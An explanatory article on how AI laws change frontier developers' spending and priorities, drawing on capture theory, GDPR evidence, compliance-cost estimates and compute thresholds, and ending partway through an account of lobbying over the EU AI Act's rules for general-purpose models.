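# How Regulation Shapes the Priorities of AI Developers, and Where Regulatory Capture Concerns Arise

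## How rules change a company's choices, and what regulatory capture means

AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules that govern how companies build, test and sell artificial intelligence systems. Some of these laws, such as data protection law, apply to almost any business, while others apply only to the few companies that train the most capable models. Laws, and the prospect of laws, change what companies spend money on, publish and delay. Companies also lobby over the wording of the laws. Economists and political scientists use the term regulatory capture for cases where an industry's own efforts turn a rule away from the public interest and towards the industry's.

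Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability are called frontier developers. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and xAI compete with them, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. There is no official list, and each law sets its own threshold, often the amount of computation used to train a model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Ball (2025) sees the small number of frontier developers as an advantage for government, because officials can keep track of a few firms without a large expansion of the state. He adds that most of the safety work he wants to encourage uses research staff and limited computing budgets. The same people and chips could be improving the next product, so a rule that requires a safety test can change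 a company's priorities even when the test costs little.

### How a rule reaches a company's budget

The most obvious effect of regulation is direct cost. A law may require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, monitor use of the model for illicit requests, write documentation, or give the model to a government laboratory before release. Much of this is fixed compliance cost, which is roughly the same whatever the company's size and so takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Economists have tried to measure this difference.

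Breaking the rule also carries an expected penalty, which is the probability of enforcement multiplied by the size of the fine. A 10 per cent chance of a $50 million fine costs a company $5 million on average. The probability of enforcement depends partly on how easily officials can check compliance. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are cheap to monitor, even where a flexible rule would achieve the same result at lower cost. One of his examples was a requirement that petrochemical plants cut emissions at every smokestack by the same percentage, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same control for much less.

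Under liability law, a court may order a company that causes harm to compensate the victims. Legislators can threaten companies with liability or reward them with protection from it. Ball proposes that developers who voluntarily accept oversight by a government-licensed private body should receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Lawyers call such an arrangement a safe harbour. Its value to a company depends on how much the company fears those lawsuits.

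Delay costs money even if the regulator eventually says yes. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler cited a finding that natural gas sold across US state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delays. Unlike gas, AI models go out of date quickly. Ball expected any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so a developer that waits six months for permission may launch into a market where rivals already offer the same thing for much less.

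A government can also shut a company out of its market, which can cost the company more than a fine because it loses all the profit it would have made there. This gives large jurisdictions more leverage than small ones. If both passed the same costly law, a developer might comply in the large jurisdiction and withhold its product from the small one.

Mandatory disclosure influences a company through the people who read what it publishes. Once a company has to publish how it tests its models, customers and journalists can compare it with its competitors, and a regulator or a plaintiff can check whether it does what it says. That gives the company a reason to test more, but also a reason to promise less. Which effect is stronger will depend on how much detail the law requires.

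Finally, companies respond to the prospect of new laws. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the legal scholar Kate Klonick's work on social media platforms, whose owners voluntarily removed content partly to forestall government regulation. For example, if a voluntary measure costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a law that would cost the company $100 million by ten percentage points, it saves $10 million in expectation and is worth adopting. A bill can therefore change a company's conduct without passing, though an outsider will have trouble telling whether the company would have made the change anyway.

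### When compliance pays

These channels fit into one inequality. A company that cares only about profit complies when

C < pF + L + M

where C is the full cost of complying, including delay and disclosure; p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish a breach; F is the fine; L is the extra damages the company expects to pay in court if it breaks the rule; and M is the profit it expects to lose through exclusion from the market or through customers' distrust.

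In a hypothetical case, complying with a rule costs a company $30 million. Breaking it carries a 10 per cent chance of a $50 million fine, plus an expected $5 million in extra damages. That averages $10 million, so the company breaks the rule. If the regulator can also withdraw the product, with a 5 per cent chance of doing so and $600 million of profit at stake, the expected cost of breaking the rule rises by $30 million to $40 million. The company then complies, even though the fine is the same.

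Real companies depart from the formula in both directions. Some managers obey a law because it is the law, and some staff would leave a company that flouted it. Other managers look for the interpretation that costs least to follow, which lowers C without achieving what the legislature intended. For a new law with no record of enforcement, any estimate of p is little better than a guess.

A second calculation explains why companies sometimes want a rule. Suppose a safety measure costs each company c and brings it a private benefit b, such as customers' trust. A company that adopts the measure alone also loses business worth s to rivals that skip it and launch sooner. If the whole industry adopts the measure, that loss disappears, and each company gains a further benefit g, because there are fewer accidents to frighten customers away from everyone. No company will act alone, yet every company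 gains from a rule that binds them all, when

b < c + s and b + g > c

Suppose c is $10 million, b is $4 million, s is $15 million and g is $9 million (again invented figures). A company that moves alone then loses $21 million, while under a common rule each company gains $3 million. A promise among the companies could easily break down, because each does even better if only the others pay. Cooperation between competitors can also raise antitrust problems, and Ball notes this risk even for sharing safety information.

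The argument holds only if the rule applies to every serious rival, including foreign ones, because otherwise s comes back. It also requires c to be a comparable burden for everyone. If $10 million is a day's revenue for one company and a year's payroll for another, a rule that solves a shared problem for the first may put the second out of business. A large company might then support the rule to improve safety or to reduce competition, and its public statements would be the same either way.

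### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Stigler built his theory on the less flattering of those motives. He wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and he listed four things an industry might want from it: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control of entry is often worth more than cash. By his figure, oil import quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. He argued that refiners preferred the quotas to a subsidy because they would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer.

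A small industry can get its way in a democracy because each voter loses only a little and has no reason to study the matter, while each company stands to gain a great deal and will supply politicians with money and votes. Stigler offered as a "plausible" conjecture that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can invest in a campaign for legislation, and frontier AI is a concentrated industry.

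Stigler's evidence for his thesis was mixed. In the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound payload limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, and a 14,000-pound limit for trucks that served only one. This difference has no obvious public purpose. Across 48 states, though, Stigler found that limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less), and where more of the roads had a high-quality surface. These factors accounted for about half of the variation. The link with road surfaces looks like ordinary public concern about damage to roads. For the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, he admitted that the results were not robust.

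Stigler argued that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, so his theory does not predict that the largest companies always win. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, against 3.8 per cent for the largest. AI bills that exempt smaller developers follow a similar pattern when they pass. Ball objects that as AI advances, a threshold that covers only the leading developers today will in time cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

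Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although scholars now treat it as the founding text on the subject. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman softened the theory by arguing that no single interest gets everything, because politicians have to balance several groups, including the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) also describes his observation that a rule can do good and still hurt competition. For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. Similarly, the US banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer but led many small banks to leave the business. Entrenchment is a useful word for the way a rule protects established companies, whether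 or not anyone intended it.

### Raising rivals' costs

How much worse does a rule have to be for competitors before a large company profits from it? Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out an answer for an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Anything that raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) makes them produce less, which lets the dominant firm charge more. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Their condition is

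ΔMC(fringe) / ΔAC(dominant) > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ) × ε(s)]

The left side is the rise in the fringe's marginal cost divided by the rise in the dominant firm's average cost. On the right, ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, ε(s) measures how strongly the fringe's output responds to price, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. If σ is one half, ε is 1 and ε(s) is 2, the right side equals 2, so the rule is profitable for the dominant firm if it raises the fringe's marginal cost by more than twice as much as the dominant firm's average cost. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, any ratio above 1 is enough.

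Unlike a price war, this strategy can work without the firm taking losses or its rivals going bankrupt. Salop and Scheffman gave the example of a mandatory product standard that excludes competitors but costs the dominant firm almost nothing. They also showed that where newcomers cannot easily enter, a rule that raises everyone's costs equally can still raise the industry's profits if marginal costs rise by more than average costs and customers are not very sensitive to price.

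The model fits AI law imperfectly. An annual audit or a safety report costs the same no matter how many customers a developer serves, so it raises average cost but not marginal cost, and it will not make an existing small rival raise its prices. The model's other danger still applies, because high average costs can drive some small firms out and keep others from entering. Evidence of entrenchment in AI should therefore appear mainly in which developers start training large models and which give up.

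### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's 1983 article used laws that close bars on Sundays to explain how companies win favorable rules, since they rarely succeed by asking for higher profits. Baptists argue publicly for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, have a commercial reason to help because the closures remove their legal competition for a day. With both groups supporting it, the law is hard to repeal.

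Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added that bootleggers care about the details of legislation. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not on drinking it. His best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power station, whether or not the station burned dirty coal. This removed the advantage of cleaner western coal, so producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states celebrated along with most environmental groups. A limit on emissions would have served the environmental purpose without protecting the eastern mines.

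In AI policy, the Baptists are people who fear that advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm, and critics cast the large developers as the bootleggers. Dickinson makes a version of this charge. He argues that technology-specific laws concentrate benefits on established companies and spread the costs over everyone else, so firms such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rely on general law, including liability for harm, and legislate rarely. Yandle similarly expected companies to prefer statutes to common law, because judges applying common law shut polluters down and an industry cannot organise a cartel around their rulings. Both arguments are predictions based on incentives, so they give good reason to be suspicious of a particular AI law but cannot establish whether companies influenced its text.

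### What would count as proof

Companies can influence regulation through more than campaign money. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the research, with an emphasis on utilities, and covers revolving doors (officials moving to industry jobs, and the reverse), lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure. It also sets out a three-tier model of a legislature, an agency and a company. The company knows its own costs, the agency can discover some of them, and the legislature depends on the agency's reports, so the company gains if it can persuade the agency to withhold what it finds. Information is likely to matter a great deal in AI, where developers know more about their models than any official does. A legislator who wants a workable law has to consult developers, which also gives them a chance to influence what it says.

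In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss carefully separate capture from influence. They define capture as regulation consistently or repeatedly moving away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They argue that anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could challenge, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

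This is a direct reply to Stigler, who held that researchers should infer a law's true purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss, quoting the economist Roger Noll, object that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners always finds some. They are just as strict about documents that seem to show capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter made a prediction. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which according to Stigler had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, comes close to their standard but does not meet it.

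Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Without interference, a rule might bring society a net benefit of $100 million. If lobbying reduces that benefit to $40 million, the capture is weak, and the public is still better off than with no rule. If lobbying turns the benefit into a net loss, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture, but this is an informed guess rather than a count of cases.

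Stigler's kind of capture adds rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for the kind that weakens rules or their enforcement, sparing the industry the cost of compliance. They think much of the recent public worry about capture concerns this kind. One of their examples is preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal authority. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss are slower to see capture when elected legislators weaken the rules, since voters can remove legislators. That caution is relevant to AI because many of the disputes concern bills.

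They concede that their standard will miss some real cases, because it demands evidence of intent and lobbyists often work in private. Failing to prove capture therefore does not show that none occurred.

### Why a company's position settles little

A developer may support a rule because it wants to exclude rivals. It may equally be like the companies in the second inequality, which would all gain from a safety measure that none can afford alone. Or it may prefer a mild law now to a harsh one later, or already do what the law requires. The economist W. Kip Viscusi described firms that already complied in the textile industry, where large companies stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust after they had met it. He presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or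 broad public support would explain the companies' silence just as well.

A company's opposition to a bill is no more conclusive. Corrosive capture usually begins with opposition, when a company attacks a bill, wins amendments that remove most of its force, and may then drop its objections. A company can also sincerely oppose a law that would protect its position, because it sees its own costs more clearly than the damage to its rivals. Some opponents are right that a bill is badly drafted, and the amendments they win improve it.

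It is more informative to compare what companies wanted with what they got, and to ask the same things about each law whichever company is involved:

1. What did companies ask for? Letters to legislators, proposed amendments and lobbying records are better evidence than speeches, because they deal with the details that Yandle thought decisive.
2. Did the text move towards the request? Successive drafts can show this. If the change came before the request, or if other groups asked for the same thing, the company's influence is harder to establish.
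3. Who bears the cost? The answer measures entrenchment, and for a fixed cost it depends heavily on whether the law exempts small developers. It reveals nothing about intent.
4. Is there a public-interest explanation for the change? An amendment that removes an unworkable duty may help a company and the public alike. The case for capture grows stronger where the companies gained, the protection became weaker, and nobody can give a reason for the change that would still make sense if the companies had never asked for it.

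## What compliance costs companies of different sizes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is the technology law for which economists have most closely measured who bears the costs. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Organisations must limit the personal data they collect, keep it secure, and let people see, correct or delete their own records. Websites generally need visitors' consent before tracking them. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The law covers two-person app studios as well as Google, so it is a useful test of what happens when small and large companies take on the same duties.

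### Websites kept Google and dropped its competitors

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. They listed the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the US, Canada and the world, a total of 28,227 different sites, and scanned 27,303 of them. Using an automated browser that appeared to be in France, they opened each home page 14 times between May and December 2018 and recorded which suppliers the page contacted.

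Within a week of the deadline, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites mostly kept the large suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. The index for the whole industry was low because the calculation treats every kind of supplier as part of one market, but it rose from 146 to 171, or 17 per cent. When they left out Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6 per cent, so those two companies account for the increase.

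This kind of entrenchment does not depend on fixed compliance costs. Website owners who share visitors' data take on legal risk, and they may think a large supplier is more likely to follow the law or is better at its job. The large supplier then gains market share even if compliance costs it as much as it costs other suppliers.

Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. The number of suppliers and the concentration index both returned to about their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6.3 per cent fewer suppliers and concentration was still 6.3 per cent higher. The recovery may look more complete than it was, because supplier use had grown by 6 per cent in the year before the deadline and would probably have kept growing. Enforcement was also weak. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google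 €100 million and Amazon €35 million, and websites may have concluded before then that they were unlikely to be caught. The study had no control group, because the law also changed how sites outside Europe behaved, and it presents the one-week figures as its most reliable.

The effect lasted longer among the websites themselves. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that less popular sites suffered more than popular ones. The resulting concentration was strongest three to nine months after the GDPR took effect and persisted after a year and a half. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) also found that small sites were vulnerable, although the effect did not change steadily with size.

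### Fewer new apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. The number of new apps each quarter fell by 47.2 per cent.

The apps that disappeared had few users, with about 3.3 per cent of the market in total. The loss of apps that were never launched probably mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed. If they could, the new cost would have deterred only the weak ideas, and the number of hits would hardly have changed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the missing apps would reduce consumers'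 benefit from the market by 32 per cent. That estimate comes from a model of demand and leaves out any gains in privacy.

There is no sign that this effect faded. About 200,000 new apps arrived each quarter before the law and only about 60,000 in 2020.

In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps by EU developers left the store, but so did between 37.7 and 50 per cent of apps from six other countries, including India and Japan. The paper's explanation is that the law affected developers everywhere, though some other worldwide change could have caused the exits. The timing and pattern of the exits support the paper's explanation. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts, left at nearly twice the rate of apps that did not, and Google's own campaigns against intrusive apps came much earlier or later. The drop in new apps is harder to attribute to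 the GDPR because it began in the second half of 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, but a gradual decline has more possible causes than a sudden one.

The study also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. These shares may be too low, because the survey could reach only developers still in business.

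### A large rise in one cost and a small rise in the total

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare companies operating only in the EU with similar companies operating only in the US. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 26 per cent less data than the American ones and used 15 per cent less computation. The paper calculates that the law had the same effect as a 22 per cent rise in the price of data.

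However, data is a small part of most companies' spending, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6 per cent for software companies and 0.1 per cent for manufacturers. Larger companies seem to have had smaller increases, though Demirer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They also left out multinationals and one-off costs, so the study provides little evidence about companies of Google's size or the cost of starting up.

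Surveys put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. By these figures, a large company pays about 41 times as much as a smaller one, but if it has 400 times the revenue, compliance takes about a tenth as large a share of its revenue.

Young companies also depend on investors, who can invest elsewhere. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018, especially with newer and data-related companies. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* gives the study's figure as a 20.6 per cent fall in deals led by US investors, relative to deals with US companies. Some investors instead joined syndicates led by European firms, which offset part of the decline.

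### How far the GDPR resembles frontier AI rules

Many of the app developers who gave up were working on products that earned very little, so a few thousand euros in compliance costs could be enough to make them quit. Competing at the frontier of AI takes far more money before any law applies. *Certified Safe* (2024) put the capital cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million and rising, which already rules out most companies. A $5 million compliance bill would add 5 per cent to that. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which discusses requiring developers to make a structured argument that a system is safe, similarly argues that the companies covered could afford the cost.

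This argument is convincing for companies already at the frontier. It is weaker for a company one step behind, which may be raising money for its first very large model from investors wary of legal risk. Very few companies are in that position, so losing one serious challenger to OpenAI or Google would noticeably reduce competition, whereas an app store can lose thousands of developers and still offer plenty of choice. AI customers could also choose suppliers the way websites did. A bank that builds a service on another company's model has to answer to its own regulators, and it may feel safer buying from a company with a large compliance department.

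The GDPR studies measure effects on competition. They contain no evidence that Google or Facebook sought the law or wrote any of it, so they support a claim of entrenchment but not of capture.

### What the EU AI Act might cost

Estimates of what AI laws cost companies are forecasts rather than measurements, and small changes in their assumptions change the results greatly. The best-known dispute concerns the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Its heaviest duties for ordinary AI products apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that grades students. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, predicted that the Act would also reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that, according to Tech Monitor, saw "no urgent need to rush to regulate" AI.

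Mueller took his main number from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS did for the Commission with two consultancies. The study estimated that compliance would add 17 per cent to the cost of a high-risk AI system if the company didn't already meet any of the requirements. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) says Mueller seems to have applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10 per cent of AI systems would bear these costs. With that assumption, Mueller's calculation gives about €3 billion. The cost would be lower still because many companies already do some of what the law requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

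The two sides also disagreed about small companies. Mueller warned that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Most of this was for a quality management system, a set of procedures for controlling and documenting how a company makes its products. CEPS had estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it €71,400 a year, but noted that a company that already had one would avoid most of the expense. Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment because they believed most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* notes more generally that the Commission excluded some costs that its supporting study had counted.

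CEPS makes the stronger case about the total cost, since an estimate for a rule on high-risk systems should not count all AI systems. But the Commission's assumption about existing procedures obscures the difference between companies that matters most for entrenchment. A medical device manufacturer probably already has a quality management system, while a software startup with ten employees probably does not. The average cost across both will look modest even if the startup's costs are ruinous.

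*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) argues that outsiders underestimate startups' compliance costs because startups record much of the work as research or administration. It criticises the EU's estimate of €29,277 a year for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17 per cent of the development cost. In its simulated accounts, tripling a startup's fixed compliance cost more than doubles its total compliance cost when variable costs are small, but raises it by only a third when variable costs are ten times larger.

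The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports a more recent estimate of €300,000 a year, with over €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The estimate comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry group with an interest in showing that the rules are expensive.

These estimates all cover companies that sell high-risk products, so they are a poor guide to costs for frontier developers, whose duties are different. The EU's voluntary code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also target large developers, requiring them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Most of the cost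 of such duties is likely to be staff time, and it should depend more on how many dangers a company tests for than on how much it spent on training. A frontier developer's compliance costs therefore can't be estimated by taking 17 per cent of its training budget.

### A worked example

Suppose complying with a frontier AI law costs $5 million a year. That might pay for ten specialists at $300,000 each, $1 million of outside testing and $1 million of legal work. These figures and the three companies below are illustrative. In the third column, the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, roughly the threshold for SB 53's heaviest duties.

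| Annual revenue | $5 million bill as a share of revenue | Share with the exemption | One week's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% | $1.25 billion |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% | $9.6 million |
| $20 million | 25% | 0% | $385,000 |

Without an exemption, the share of revenue that the smallest company spends on compliance is more than 3,000 times the share that the largest company spends. If companies below a revenue threshold are exempt, the smallest company pays nothing, and no company pays more than 1 per cent of its revenue. In general, the largest share any company can pay is the fixed cost of compliance divided by the threshold, so a legislature that knows roughly what compliance costs can limit that share by choosing the threshold.

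The exemption creates a smaller problem at the boundary. If one more customer pushes a company's revenue past $500 million, the company faces $5 million in compliance costs. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $25 million in sales to offset that cost. Some companies might delay a sale or move revenue into a different year to stay exempt. Phasing in the duties or averaging revenue over several years would help.

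Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A developer with $20 million in revenue that trains a $100 million model depends on its investors' money. For those investors, a $5 million compliance cost is 5 per cent of the cost of the training run, though they may still object to spending it on anything that does not improve the model.

### Fines and delays

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which the largest company in the table earns in about eight minutes. If one such fine were the only consequence, spending $5 million on compliance would cost the company more than breaking the law, even if it were certain to be fined. The company might still comply to avoid lawsuits, damage to its reputation, or several fines at once.

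The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the $65 billion company, 3 per cent is $1.95 billion. A profit-seeking company would spend the $5 million to avoid even a 0.3 per cent chance of that fine. Officials can also require a company to recall a model, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

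Some indirect evidence from the GDPR suggests that companies react to fines based on worldwide revenue. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than websites with a large share. They conjecture that the websites with a small share had more to lose relative to their European business, since a fine would be a percentage of worldwide revenue.

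The €15 million alternative makes the maximum European fine larger relative to turnover for small companies. That sum is more than 3 per cent of annual turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, and 75 per cent for a company with turnover of €20 million. Regulators can impose much smaller fines, but a cautious investor will consider the maximum.

Delay affects companies differently from paperwork. If a law holds up a new model for a week, the $65 billion company could lose up to $1.25 billion in sales during that week. The true loss would normally be much smaller, because customers would go on paying for the existing models and many would buy the new one later. If the new model accounted for a tenth of revenue, the figure would be at most $125 million, which is still 25 times the annual compliance bill. (The loss could continue after the week ended if customers had signed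 long contracts with a competitor.)

On this simple measure, a week's delay costs any company, large or small, about 2 per cent of its annual revenue. A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, and $5 million is 13 weeks' revenue for the $20 million company. A large developer that cared only about profit would therefore prefer more reports and audits to a system of prior approval, even though its smallest competitors might prefer the opposite. This is a reason to examine what kind of obligation companies ask for, as well as whether they support a bill.

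### Why a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year

The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Because developers keep buying more and better chips, a fixed threshold covers more models each year. If every company's training runs grow fourfold each year, for example, a company that uses a tenth of the leader's compute will cross any fixed threshold about 20 months after the leader.

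*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how quickly this would happen. It cites the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. The growth rates in the paper's median forecast imply about 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. For 10^26, the median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81, so a threshold ten times higher would postpone the problem by about two years. The forecast counts models, and one company may train several, so the number of companies affected would be smaller.

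This supports Ball's worry that thresholds written for today's leaders will eventually cover companies that are much less able to comply. The burden may also grow relative to what those companies spend. If a training run of a given size costs $50 million today and $10 million in a few years, a $5 million compliance bill rises from 10 per cent of the training cost to 50 per cent.

Judgments about where the frontier lies go out of date just as fast. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) described 10^25 as "at the frontier" and 10^26 as above it. The lower threshold, which the investor David Sacks has objected to, now looks more like a test of whether a company trains large models at all.

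That does not necessarily mean the threshold should rise. If a model trained with 10^25 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous after another company trains a bigger one. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. Better data and designs can make a model more capable without more computation, so a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous small model while covering a harmless large one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests using compute as a first filter to identify models that officials should examine more closely. Officials could then spare a company the more expensive duties if its model turned out to be harmless.

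### Indexed thresholds and revenue thresholds

One remedy is to make the threshold rise automatically over time. A law could cover only models trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest model in the world. That would stop the list of covered companies from growing just because everyone was using more computation. But developers often keep their training figures secret, so a small company might not know whether the law applied to it. The leading company could also exempt its competitors, even those whose models were still dangerous, by training a much larger model. A threshold that doubled every year would be easier to plan for, but the legislature would have to guess the rate of progress.

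A revenue threshold addresses entrenchment more directly than a compute threshold, which a company can pass without becoming any richer. As AI companies grow, more of them will pass $500 million in revenue, but each will then have at least that much revenue to cover the cost of compliance. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing would be exempt, no matter how capable its model was.

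SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that pass both the compute and revenue thresholds. This protects small companies well, but it leaves out well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell. A legislature could cover those laboratories by adding a training-spending threshold as an alternative to the revenue threshold. If the spending threshold were $100 million, a $5 million compliance bill would be at most 5 per cent of a newly covered company's training spending.

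## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The threshold of 10^25 operations was a late addition to the EU's AI Act. The Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, which other companies can adapt to many tasks. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but the developer of the underlying model would not. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes minutes in which the Commission explained that it saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, because the law covered only high-risk uses. Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and obtained the minutes through freedom of information requests.

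### Lobbying over who should comply

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, added general-purpose AI to the draft Act. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed requirements for the developers of these models that were milder than those for high-risk systems and let companies check their own compliance. Google told the Commission that the proposal put the whole burden on model providers. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the Council next, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a developer cannot meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing what people will use it for.

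Microsoft had a point, because the high-risk rules require a company to assess a product against its intended purpose. But only the model's developer knows how it trained and tested the model. If the law covered only the business that builds a hiring tool on top, that business would have to vouch for a model it could not inspect, and it would often be much smaller than the developer. According to Schyns, large technology companies asked small firms to sign a letter opposing the new rules, written by BSA, a software trade group that Microsoft set up in 1988. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign because it saw no benefit for them. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, did sign, and said that many European start-ups would also fall under the proposed duties.

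In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although people could put it to high-risk uses. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made the paper public in TIME the following June, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation. OpenAI wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also wanted them to exclude uses such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to review from the high-risk category, and to let companies make safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment.

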